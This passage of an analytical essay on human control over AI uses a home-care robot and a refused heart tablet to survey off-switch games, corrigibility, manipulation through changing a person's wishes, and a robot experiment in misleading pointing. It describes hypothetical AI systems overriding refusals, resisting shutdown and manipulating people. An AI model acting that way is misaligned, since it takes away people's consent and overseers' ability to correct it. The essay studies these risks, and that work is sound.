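For Chin and colleagues, a claim about control must specify who is in control and at what level, since people can control a higher goal without controlling each step towards it. In the example of the heart tablet in the tea, the robot may reliably achieve the man's long-term goal of staying healthy, but it prevents him from deciding that tonight he would rather not feel dizzy. The definition of control includes being able to change goals, so he has lost some control even if the robot is right about his health.

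The definition works less well when the robot changes the man's goals. Chin and colleagues discuss recommendation systems that radicalise people, which they count as a loss of control if people's new goals no longer serve their higher ones. They add that people can be in control whether or not their goals are good. Suppose the robot mentions the man's daughter every evening until he asks for the tablet himself. He now has an attainable goal and reliably achieves it, so he is in control by this definition unless the tablet conflicts with something he cares about more.

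### Is more control always better?

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that the value of control depends on what is being controlled, so people should not always have as much control over machines as possible. Many philosophers think that self-control is good in itself, whereas it is wrong to want complete control over another person. Nyholm concludes that control over AI is good if it is a form of self-control, but questionable if the machine represents a person, as a robot that looks and acts like a human might. With ordinary tools, control is usually good simply because it keeps people safe.

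For a care robot, the worry about what control symbolises seems weak. Even if ordering around a machine with a human face is distasteful, the man still needs to be able to stop it from drugging his tea, and the manufacturer could give it a less human face. According to Chin and colleagues, Vacek replied to Nyholm that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable.

Nyholm's underlying reason is stronger when one person uses the robot to control another. If the robot has learned which words work on the man, a nurse with complete control over it would also have a great deal of control over him. Giving her more control over the robot could leave him with less control over his own life.

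The link with self-control also complicates the case against overriding. Suppose the man tells the robot one morning not to pour him a third whisky, even if he asks for it later. When the robot refuses him that evening, it ignores his latest instruction but follows one he gave for exactly this situation. Unlike in the heart tablet case, the robot doesn't have to guess what he would have wanted.

Nyholm also treats control as a matter of degree. How much control a person has over something depends on how well it follows their values or instructions, how well they understand and can monitor it, how precisely they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. Control can also be more or less robust. A poor driver may control a car in good weather but not in the rain. Similarly, a robot with a partial model of the man may give him good control on most days but very little on the day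 he confuses two drugs.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table shows how these accounts and the reasons-based one apply to the Panadol (misreading), the heart tablet in the tea (overriding) and the evening remarks about the man's daughter (influence).

| Account | Misreading | Overriding | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness to reasons (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Lost, because the robot responds to his request but not to his wish to take medicine safely | Lost, unless his wish to stay healthy takes priority over his refusal | Unclear, because the robot follows his present reasons, but these may not really be his own |
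| Control gap (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks) | A gap, unless something else prevents the second dose | A gap, if a moral agent would have respected his refusal | A gap, if a moral agent wouldn't have put this pressure on him |
| Limits set beforehand (Wood) | Kept by whoever deployed the robot, if they could foresee the mistake | Kept by whoever chose this policy, but not by the man | Probably lost, because he lets the robot guide his will |
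| Setting and achieving goals (Chin and colleagues) | Lost, because the robot misjudges his goal | Lost, because he can't change his goal | Kept, unless his new wish conflicts with a higher goal |
| Degrees of control (Nyholm) | Partial, because he can stop the robot but doesn't understand what it is giving him | Low, because he can't intervene | Apparently high, because the robot does what he asks and he can still stop it |

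When the robot misreads the man, the accounts disagree mainly about when something went wrong and who was at fault. For Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, the gap existed before the man asked for anything. Wood would say that a nurse who knew about the problem and deployed the robot anyway had control and used it carelessly. Wood's account makes it easy to hold her responsible, but the man had no part in her decision and still didn't direct what happened to him.

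The same difference matters when the robot overrides him. If the nurse programmed it to give him the tablet whatever he said, it extends her will very effectively. This can count as meaningful human control on Wood's account, and also on the reasons-based account if the relevant reasons are hers. Chin and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by asking who is in control. Here, only the nurse controls whether he takes the tablet.

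The accounts disagree most about influence. Under the goal-based definition, control depends on what the man wants now, so if the robot changes his wishes more thoroughly, he may no longer count as having lost control. Suppose the robot persuades him to want the tablet, but the tablet makes him unsteady, and he cares more about walking safely than about his heart. His new wish then conflicts with a higher goal, and he has lost some control. If the robot also persuades him that walking doesn't matter, the conflict is gone and he counts as being in control again.

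Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can avoid this result because they ask how a moral agent would have treated the man. Their question seems closer to what is wrong with the robot's behaviour, but a designer would still need to know which ways of persuading him a moral agent would use. Wood can object that the man has let a machine guide him. But people also let doctors guide them, often for good reasons, so Wood would need to explain when accepting advice becomes giving up one's will.

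## Accepting correction from a person whose wishes are uncertain

A home-care robot could override an old man by crushing a heart tablet he has refused into his tea, while still trying to do what he wants. Computer scientists have studied this kind of overriding with simple games in which a machine is designed to satisfy a person's wishes but doesn't know exactly what they are. The games show when such a machine has a reason for *deference*, which means leaving a decision to the person or accepting their correction, and which mistakes about the person remove that reason.

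### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stay switched on, whatever the goal is. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks what would give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot has three options. It can act without consulting the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human, who either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0. The robot and the human always receive the same payoff.

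Suppose the human is rational, which here means allowing the action exactly when U is positive. Deferring then yields whichever is larger, U or 0. If E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without the human, the robot can only choose between acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. Deferring is never worse than the better of these:

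E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The proof is that max(U, 0) is always at least U, so its average is at least E[U]. It is also never below 0, so its average is at least 0. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better, because the human will allow the action only if it is good.

Waiting for the human's answer helps only because the answer depends on U. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would yield either U or 0 by chance, which on average is never worth more than the better of the two. A robot that models the human as just another source of random events therefore has no reason to wait for an answer.

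In an example with invented numbers, the heart tablet is worth +10 to the man tonight if he cares more about his heart than about a clear head, and −20 if he doesn't. The robot gives the first possibility a probability of 0.6. It can put the tablet in his tea, leave it in the drawer, or offer it to him and accept his answer.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Leaving the tablet in the drawer is worth 0.
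- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

People make mistakes, so suppose he gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whichever answer is right. He then accepts a good tablet nine times in ten and a bad one once in ten, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6, which is still much better than the alternatives. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly simplifies the game to two probabilities, one for what the human prefers and one for whether the human is rational.

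Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² × R − |μ| × C

R measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as it gets better, and C is the probability that the human will go against the robot's best guess. Uncertainty (σ²) therefore favours deferring, but only in proportion to how well the human's answers follow what is good for them. A strong expectation that the action is good or bad (|μ|) counts against deferring. The paper's example of when not to defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler cannot judge its driving.

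### How confidence turns into overriding

Now suppose the robot overestimates the probability that the man is better off with the tablet. The correct figure is still 0.6, but the robot puts it at 0.95, based on months of records of him taking the tablet without complaint. It knows that he errs one time in ten. It calculates that acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 and deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45, so it puts the tablet in his tea instead of deferring to him.

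It expects to gain 0.05 by doing so. In fact acting is worth −2 and deferring 4.6, so the man loses 6.6.

The point at which the robot stops deferring is easy to find, because acting and deferring differ only when he would say no. Let p be the robot's probability that the tablet is good for him. If it is good, he wrongly refuses it one time in ten and loses 10, so deferring costs 1 on average. If it is bad, he rightly refuses it nine times in ten and avoids a loss of 20, so deferring saves 18. The advantage of acting is therefore

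p × 1 − (1 − p) × 18 = 19p − 18

which is positive when p is greater than 18/19, or about 0.947. Deferring can never cost more than 1 compared with acting, but it can save up to 18. A designer who doubts the robot's probabilities has good reason to make it defer even above the threshold.

The same threshold determines what the robot would do if it asked him first and he said no. At p = 0.95, the odds that the tablet is good for him are 19 to 1. He is nine times as likely to refuse if the tablet is bad for him as if it is good, so a refusal cuts the odds to 19 to 9, or a little over 2 to 1. A wrongly given tablet does twice as much harm as a rightly given one does good, so the robot gives it whenever the odds are above 2 to 1. It therefore overrides him, even though it has taken his refusal into account as Bayes' rule requires. With the correct starting probability of 0.6, a refusal would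 have reduced the odds to 1 to 6, and giving the tablet would have been worth about −16.

For a benefit G, a harm L and an error rate e, the robot overrides when

p ÷ (1 − p) > ((1 − e) ÷ e) × (L ÷ G)

If a person never errs, a system has no reason to resist their correction, however confident it is about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot completely certain of what a human wants has a reason to resist correction unless the human is perfectly rational.

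A robot designed to be very unsure of itself learns little from what it sees and is of little use. In the paper's simulations, people got the most value when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. The loss from excessive uncertainty grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot so certain that it resists correction and one so uncertain that it asks too often to be helpful.

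More recent work derives the robot's uncertainty from data. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the human send the robot a list of preferences, such as liking a risotto better with one amount of butter than with another. The robot fits a statistical model to the list and then chooses whether to cook a new recipe, ask first or do nothing. They confirm that, when the human sometimes errs, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Their example also shows that the robot can learn from plain comparisons which of two risottos somebody prefers, but not by how much, which matters because the threshold for overriding depends on how the harm compares with the benefit.

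### Refusals that make no sense to the robot

An ordinary estimate of 0.95 would fall as the man kept refusing, but in practice this depends on what the robot's model allows him to care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this in a longer game, where a person gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from the orders.

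If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, the best robot does better on average than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it ends up following only the orders that are best. Milli and colleagues think people sometimes want a robot to disobey. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

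In the simulations, a robot whose model of the person's preferences was missing relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct model, and still eventually gained the full benefit of its independence.

The heart tablet example shows why. Suppose the robot's model covers the man's heart and the taste of the tablet, but not dizziness. His refusal then looks like a large sacrifice to avoid a slightly bitter taste, which the robot can most easily explain as a mistake. If no weighting of the features in the model would make his order the best choice, a robot of this kind never follows that order, however often he repeats it. Including an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the cup, has the opposite effect. It gives the robot one more possible reason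 for his refusal, so the robot is more inclined to obey until the evidence shows that he doesn't care about the colour.

A robot may do no harm by misjudging how reliable a person is in general. Milli and colleagues prove this for a robot that uses no prior and estimates the weights the person places on different goals by picking those that make the person's orders most likely. The error only rescales the estimated weights, so the robot chooses the same action. The result does not hold for a robot that combines the orders with a prior, because the prior counts for more when the robot's estimate of the person's reliability is lower. The proof also assumes that the person's mistakes follow the noisy-choice rule, so it does not cover someone who refuses everything when tired.

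They also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order, whether it would have followed that order if it were the first it had received. If the robot started with no assumptions about what the person wants, it should almost always pass this check, since a single order is usually easy to explain. If it often fails, its model is probably missing features, and it should go on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them later when none were.

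*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) identifies a gap in the check. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a type of game in which a robot and a human share a goal that only the human knows. The off-switch game is an example. Suppose the man takes half a tablet every evening, but the robot records this only as "takes tablet". The robot predicts him perfectly throughout the trial period and passes the check, but then starts giving him whole tablets.

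Carey's main example concerns a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows which. In one case in ten, somebody has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot values the disaster at +54. This robot is uncertain about what the human wants, as the off-switch result requires, but it values the risky action more highly under every possibility it considers, so nothing the human tells it can change its choice. The error and the disaster coincide in 5 per cent of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the average payoff. The most anyone can gain in this game is 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

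If the programmers instead force the robot to shut down on command, the human can benefit, gaining 0.9 on average. But the robot will avoid the switch if it can find a way to. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down, and nobody gains anything. Carey also tried giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This worked when avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off, but failed when it left the robot slightly better off.

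The earlier theorems remain correct, but they assume that the robot's possible models of the human include the true one. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when that assumption is false. He recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even if the programmers have made serious mistakes elsewhere. He also recommends that the system have no incentive to remove the module.

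### Knowing something the person doesn't

A robot can also have a reason to bypass people even when its model of them is accurate. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where each side can see things that the other can't.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

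| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, users with version 1.0 should refuse, since they would lose 1 on average, and users with version 2.0 should agree, since they would gain 2. This policy is worth 1 on average across all four combinations. The assistant does better by running legacy code at once, since that code at worst fails harmlessly, and asking only about modern code. This is worth (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore has the assistant act without permission half the time, even though the users are perfectly rational and it has exactly the same goals as they do.

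Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant loses nothing by always deferring if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if users know only the first digit of their version number. If they know the full number, it should run one of the two kinds of code without asking. Better-informed users catch more of the serious failures with the other kind, so the assistant does better by asking only about that kind.

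Letting the assistant explain itself brings the full benefit only if it can convey everything it has seen. A limited channel can make matters worse. In one constructed example, a single additional message changes the assistant from always asking to hardly ever asking. These results prove that such cases exist in a single round with rational people and no penalty for asking, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice.

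Going ahead without asking benefits the user on average, so the assistant isn't misjudging the user by doing it. But a user with version 2.0 and legacy code loses 1 and gets no chance to object. A user who discovers what happened also can't easily tell whether the assistant had more information about the code or was too confident about what the user wanted.

### When nothing is left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the tablet example, deferring to a man who errs one time in ten is worth 4.6. If the robot could find out for itself whether the tablet is good for him, it would give the tablet only when it was, which is worth 6. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass him if finding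 out reduces that value by less than 1.4.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the general form of this the problem of *fully updated deference*. The machine's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about what the person wants, which shrinks as it learns. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and act on the result. This might be harmless if its way of learning leads to the truth, but otherwise the machine will be confident, wrong and no longer open to correction.

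Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that mistakenly concludes that people want the universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It has reason to listen to people only until they tell it which colour they prefer. A care robot could be in a similar position if it assumed that its patient wants to live as long as possible and was unsure only about when he prefers to take his tablet. If he refused the tablet at supper, the robot would infer that he would rather take it at breakfast, and would not consider that he may not want it at all.

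The same article reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell argued that teaching machines to learn what people value is real progress even if the learning is imperfect, much as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that this approach could help people build a machine that never needs correcting. But he replied that if the learning rule arrives at the wrong values, having learned them from people does not make the machine accept being switched off. Russell also argued that such a machine would let itself be switched off in the end, because it would start from a weak prior and converge only gradually.

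Defenders of the approach can add that the problem lies in the prior. If the machine's hypotheses include the truth about what people value, and it has learned everything there is to learn, then its refusal to shut down is correct. This is true, but most of the critics' objection still holds, because nobody can currently write down a prior that is sure to include that truth. Carey found the same weakness in a different way.

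A robot can also stop learning before it is certain of a person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that this can happen when the robot infers goals by watching. If the best action for the person's real goal is also a best action for another goal, seeing it can't make the robot certain of the real one, even if the person never errs. The paper links this limit to the robot's resistance to correction. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that the man wants his umbrella, which is in the same drawer as his keys. Watching him open the drawer leaves its confidence at 95 per cent. His saying "no, the keys" would still be informative, but a robot whose confidence is above the threshold may not wait to hear it.

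A home-care robot is perhaps more dangerous if it wrongly concludes early on that it has learned a person's wishes than if it has actually learned them. The games treat those wishes as fixed, but people change their minds. If the robot's model allows for this, the robot continues to have more to learn, and so has a lasting reason to accept correction.

### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Several recent papers look for other reasons a machine might accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes a machine that already tries to serve a person's wishes, and building one is an unsolved problem. It instead proposes a method for converting any goal into a version under which the machine shuts down on request and has no incentive to prevent or provoke the request. An extension of the method covers any new machines that the original machine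 builds.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate objectives guarantees that a machine accepts correction in a single round of the game that Garber and colleagues devised, in which each side has private information. The definitions cover a working off switch, truthfulness and a preference for actions that people can undo. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework of this type, by Nayebi, as *lexicographic*, meaning that a higher-ranked objective always comes first, however much a lower-ranked one would gain. A care robot with such a ranking would put the tablet away when the man refused it, whether its estimate was 0.6 or 0.999.

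Such a robot would also obey his mistaken refusals. In the example, this loses at most 1 point on average compared with overriding him, which is small next to the 6.6 points lost through the error it guards against. The loss is greater where a mistaken refusal could kill him. A theorem about a robot's objectives also depends on the robot recognising a refusal. If he silently pushes the tablet away and the robot classifies this as clumsiness, ranking its objectives differently will not help him.

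*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the robot uncertain about the human's wishes and also lets it block or cause its own shutdown. It requires that the human's preferences about shutdown be independent of their other preferences, so that the robot can't trade one for the other. *Incomplete* preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, and *non-Archimedean* utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, much like the lexicographic ranking.

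It is also unclear how closely real systems resemble the uncertain robot of the game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that AI systems usually behave as if their goal were settled, in which case the off-switch argument wouldn't apply to them. It also notes Paul Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference could make acceptance of correction stable by itself. On that view, a machine may defer because of how people trained it, even if it has never calculated that deferring would lead to a better outcome.

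### Which errors lead to overriding

The table below uses the tablet example to compare different errors by the robot. In every row, the tablet is in fact good for the man with probability 0.6, a bad tablet does him 20 units of harm, and he errs one time in ten. The robot is wrong about one or two of these figures and chooses whatever looks best to it. The last column shows how much he loses compared with having a robot that defers.

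| The robot's mistaken belief | Its value for acting | Its value for deferring | What it does | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good with probability 0.95 | 8.5 | 8.45 | Overrides | 6.6 |
| Good with probability 0.9 | 7 | 7.9 | Defers | 0 |
| Good with probability 0.1 | −17 | −0.9 | Does nothing | 4.6 |
| A bad tablet costs him only 1 | 5.6 | 5.36 | Overrides | 6.6 |
| He errs half the time | −2 | −1 | Does nothing | 4.6 |
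| He never errs | −2 | 6 | Defers | 0 |
| Good with probability 0.9, and he errs one time in five | 7 | 6.8 | Overrides | 6.6 |

The robot overrides him only if it expects a benefit from acting, and a larger one than from hearing him out. It can come to expect this by overestimating how likely he is to benefit and underestimating the harm if he doesn't. A low opinion of his judgement isn't enough by itself. A robot that correctly puts the probability of benefit at 0.6, but thinks his judgement is no better than a coin toss, leaves the tablet in the drawer. But a low opinion of his judgement makes moderate overconfidence dangerous, as the last row shows, where either mistake alone would have left the robot deferring.

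In these games, errors that make the robot timid or too trusting of the person don't lead it to override him. Errors that leave the comparison unchanged, such as doubling all the benefits and harms, don't either. Timidity still has drawbacks. If he has asked for the tablet and the robot won't bring it, that is also a way of not listening to him.

A robot can correct these errors about quantities with experience if its model allows for the true values. Omissions are more serious. If the model leaves out dizziness, the robot underestimates the tablet's harm and also treats his sensible refusals as mistakes. Both errors push it towards overriding him, and further refusals may not correct this. A model with too many features errs on the safe side.

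A robot that trusted him completely would not override him, but it would be more likely to misread what he wants. In the Panadol case he has asked for the second dose, so a robot that treats his request as infallible gives it to him. An overseer worried about a robot that ignores refusals would want it to trust him more, while a pharmacist worried about one that grants every request would want it to trust him less. Instead of using a single level of trust, the robot could treat his refusals as more reliable than his requests whenever the action is hard to undo.

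### What the games leave out

Most of these models assume that the robot loses nothing by asking. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results depend on this assumption. At p = 0.9, deferring is worth only 0.9 points more than acting, so a robot that deducted 1 point for waking him would act without asking. The games also last one round or treat each round as separate, but a man whom the robot has overridden once may stop bothering to refuse. They also treat his answer as fixed, although a robot that can predict his answer may also be able to change it.

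The game usually has only one human, who is both the controller and the overseer. If the man refuses the tablet and the nurse has told the robot to give it, the theorems don't settle which of them the robot should obey. They also assume that a definite number U describes what the tablet is worth to him. Kozlovski's cases of underdetermined reasons cast doubt on this assumption, and the work on incomplete preferences, including part of the paper by Benavoli and colleagues, is an attempt to do without it.

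The most important omission is that the payoffs ignore whether he consents. U depends only on the action, so the tablet has the same value whether he swallows it willingly or drinks it unknowingly in his tea. His refusal matters only as evidence of what is good for him, and a robot with better evidence may set it aside. Most people would say he is entitled to refuse even when he is wrong. A designer could subtract a penalty from U for acting against his will. This would raise the threshold for overriding him, but the robot would then have to estimate how much he minds. Or the designer could make his refusal final, at least for what goes into his own body, regardless of the robot's estimate of his wishes.

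## Changing the beliefs and wishes of the person in control

A rule that stops a home-care robot from giving an old man a heart tablet against his will protects him only while he keeps refusing. The robot can still mention his daughter's worries every evening until he asks for the tablet. It then has a clear instruction from the person it serves, and most accounts of control require it to follow that instruction.

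Influence is therefore the hardest case for the tracking condition. When the robot misreads or overrides the man, its behaviour does not match his reasons, and someone who compares the two can find the failure. But the robot can also change his reasons to fit its behaviour, and the two may then match so well that comparing them reveals no failure.

Influence also removes the point of asking him. In the earlier example, offering him the tablet and accepting his answer was worth 4.6 on average, because he mostly refused it when it was bad for him. If the robot can always get him to consent, his consent no longer indicates whether the tablet is good for him, and asking is worth only −2, the same as crushing the tablet into his tea.

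### Is an implanted reason one's own?

Guidance control, the theory behind the tracking condition, requires that the mechanism that leads a person to act be their own, in the sense that they have taken responsibility for it. This requirement seems directly relevant to this case.

The man easily passes this test. He knows that taking the tablet affects his health, and he correctly expects it to please his daughter. The robot kept giving him one well-chosen reason to take it but left his way of making decisions intact, whereas a brainwasher would have replaced it.

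A stricter clause could require him to know where his wish came from. He doesn't know that the robot mentions his daughter because its records show that this works, so he wouldn't meet this requirement, but hardly anybody would. For example, he may take sugar in his tea because his mother did, without ever having thought about it, and the wish for sugar is still his.

Another possibility is to ask what he thinks of his new wish. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) cites Harry Frankfurt's view that preferences about one's own preferences are essential to being a person. On this view, the man might own the wish if he is glad, on reflection, to have it, but the robot can influence his reflections too.

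A better test, the one that exposed the wolf classifier, is to ask what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose the tablet had made the man so unsteady that he had good reason to refuse it. An honest nurse would have told him so, and he could have said no. The robot would have kept trying remarks until one worked. He would have come to want the tablet whatever it did to him, so the robot is following a wish that no longer depends on his reasons. This test also has a gap, because a robot that used its remarks only when the tablet was good for him would pass, even though he would have no more say than before.

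When people act through machines, ownership becomes the tracing condition. The condition fails if the robot found the remark in its records and nobody knows about it, because then nobody can answer for it. It holds if the manufacturer knows about the remark and is willing to answer for it, though the man is no better off. The condition therefore rules out influence that nobody has noticed but still allows somebody else to choose to influence him.

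The man can stop directing what happens to him even if nobody intended that, so an account of control can't depend on whether influence must be intentional to count as manipulation. We may still need to find an intention before we can call somebody a manipulator and blame them.

### Whose wishes should count

Designers face the same problem mathematically. A machine that maximises a person's satisfaction needs a rule for what counts as satisfaction when the person changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of decision-making to cover such changes.

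The standard model has a single reward function R. The extended model replaces it with R_θ, where θ is the person's *cognitive state*, which includes anything that affects how they rate an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change this state. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best under every cognitive state the person could end up in.

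Suppose the robot has two evenings with the man. On each, it can help him with his dizziness, perhaps by going through his medicines with a pharmacist, or mention his daughter until he takes the tablet. As he is now, he would give an evening of help 4 points and an evening of remarks −2. One evening of remarks changes him for good. After that, he would give help 1 point and remarks 12, because he has come to see them as a kindness to his family. Doing nothing is worth 0 in either state. The robot can earn his approval or alter what he approves of, and its total depends on who does the rating:

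| Plan for the two evenings | The man as he is each evening | The man as he was at the start | The man as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, help | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Help, remarks | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Remarks, help | −2 + 1 = −1 | 2 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| Remarks, remarks | −2 + 12 = 10 | −4 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

If the robot maximises his approval as he gives it, it mentions his daughter on both evenings. Compared with helping him, this loses 6 points on the first evening and gains 8 on the second. His approval on the second evening is sincere, and nobody has lied. A robot that planned only one evening ahead would help him both times, because helping would score 4 each time and mentioning his daughter would score −2.

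Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible states, an irreversible change from one to the other, and a machine that maximises the total approval the person gives over time. They prove that the machine will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average approval afterwards can exceed the best average available without the change. Any approval lost in making the change is lost only once, so the lasting gain eventually outweighs it. Recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

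Making a system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives and creates others. For example, clickbait gets more clicks today but damages the user's trust, so only a system that plans beyond today has an incentive to avoid it.

In the example, the robot behaves well if it goes by what the man wanted at the start. But going by people's initial wishes can lock them into wishes they would have outgrown. A therapy chatbot that went by a patient's first ratings might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he approved of when he arrived. Going by initial wishes also doesn't guarantee that the machine will leave those wishes alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. Once he is a poet he hates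 it, but the assistant keeps him at it because his earlier self would have approved.

The paper compares eight ways of making the choice, and each has a cost:

| What the machine goes by | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's wishes at each moment | It gains by making the person easier to please |
| Their wishes at the end | It can ignore everything they wanted before it changed them |
| Their wishes at the start | It may lock these in, or change the person in order to satisfy them |
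| The wishes they would have had without the machine | It can't help them improve on these, and may still influence them |
| Their wishes at each moment, with a ban on altering how those wishes develop | It may have to do almost nothing |
| Their wishes now, with no thought for later | It is less capable, and may still choose clickbait |
| One privileged set of wishes | Somebody has to decide which set is the right one |
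| Every set of wishes they could come to have, none of which may fare worse than if the machine did nothing | It may have to do nothing at all |

The last rule is the most cautious about harm, but it can still allow some influence. In the example, helping on one evening and making remarks on the other is worth 2 to the man as he was and 13 to the man as he would become. Both are better than nothing, and no other plan is better for one without being worse for the other. So the rule allows an evening of pressure as long as an evening of help makes up for it.

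Adding the changed man's 12 points to the earlier man's points assumes that both are on the same scale, which philosophers dispute. Someone who defends counting approval as it comes could argue that the 12 points are as real as anyone's, but that would not show that the scales match. It would help if everyone had one true set of wishes behind the changing ones, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could find it. Designers would need either a complete account of human error or a person who was perfectly informed and calm when answering.

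Ratings alone aren't enough to identify which changes are objectionable. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In another, it can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to go and exercise. Both people initially give 10 points for being left alone and −100 for being influenced. Once changed, they give −100 for being left alone and 100 for being influenced. Over three steps, influencing them earns 100 points and leaving them alone earns 30. Most people would object to what happens to Bob and many would welcome what happens to Diana, but the scores are the same. The cases differ in how each person came to change, which the ratings leave out.

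### How little understanding it takes

A machine may not need theory of mind to change what somebody wants, because any system that learns which of its actions lead to which results can learn that certain sentences get a man to take his tablet. Two robots could both have a reason to mention his daughter. One might represent that he feels guilty because he believes she lies awake worrying. The other might record only that he takes the tablet on seven evenings in ten after a remark about her, and on three in ten otherwise.

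If the second robot could also predict what he would say about his guilt, and how he would react if his daughter told him she slept perfectly well, it would be hard to deny that it had a theory of mind. But it doesn't need those predictions to get him to take the tablet. It does lack the ability to cope with something new. If he falls out with his daughter, it will have to try other remarks until one works, while a robot that represents his beliefs might find a good one first time. Theory of mind makes influence faster and more flexible, but a machine can do without it if it has enough attempts.

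An experiment with two small humanoid robots shows that a very crude model can be sufficient. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), one robot played a person choosing between two buttons, only one of which was correct. The other robot knew which, and could go to either button, point to either, or do nothing. It guessed the player's goal from the direction she was walking and assumed she would go wherever it pointed.

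About once a second, the assistant predicted where each of its five options would leave the player and gave each outcome a score:

q = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Here d is her final distance from the wrong button in metres. The score is about 0.08 if she ends on that button and almost 1 if she ends a metre away. An assistant that maximised her score waved and pointed to the correct button when she headed for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone.

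Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of the program. When the robot maximised its own score instead of hers, it went to the correct button itself and ignored what she was doing. When it maximised −q, it waited until she was heading for the correct button and then pointed her to the wrong one. Its predictions about her were the same in all three versions. The experiment shows that a machine can model somebody accurately without using the model for their benefit. It doesn't show that people are this easy to mislead, because the player was a robot programmed to follow the pointing.

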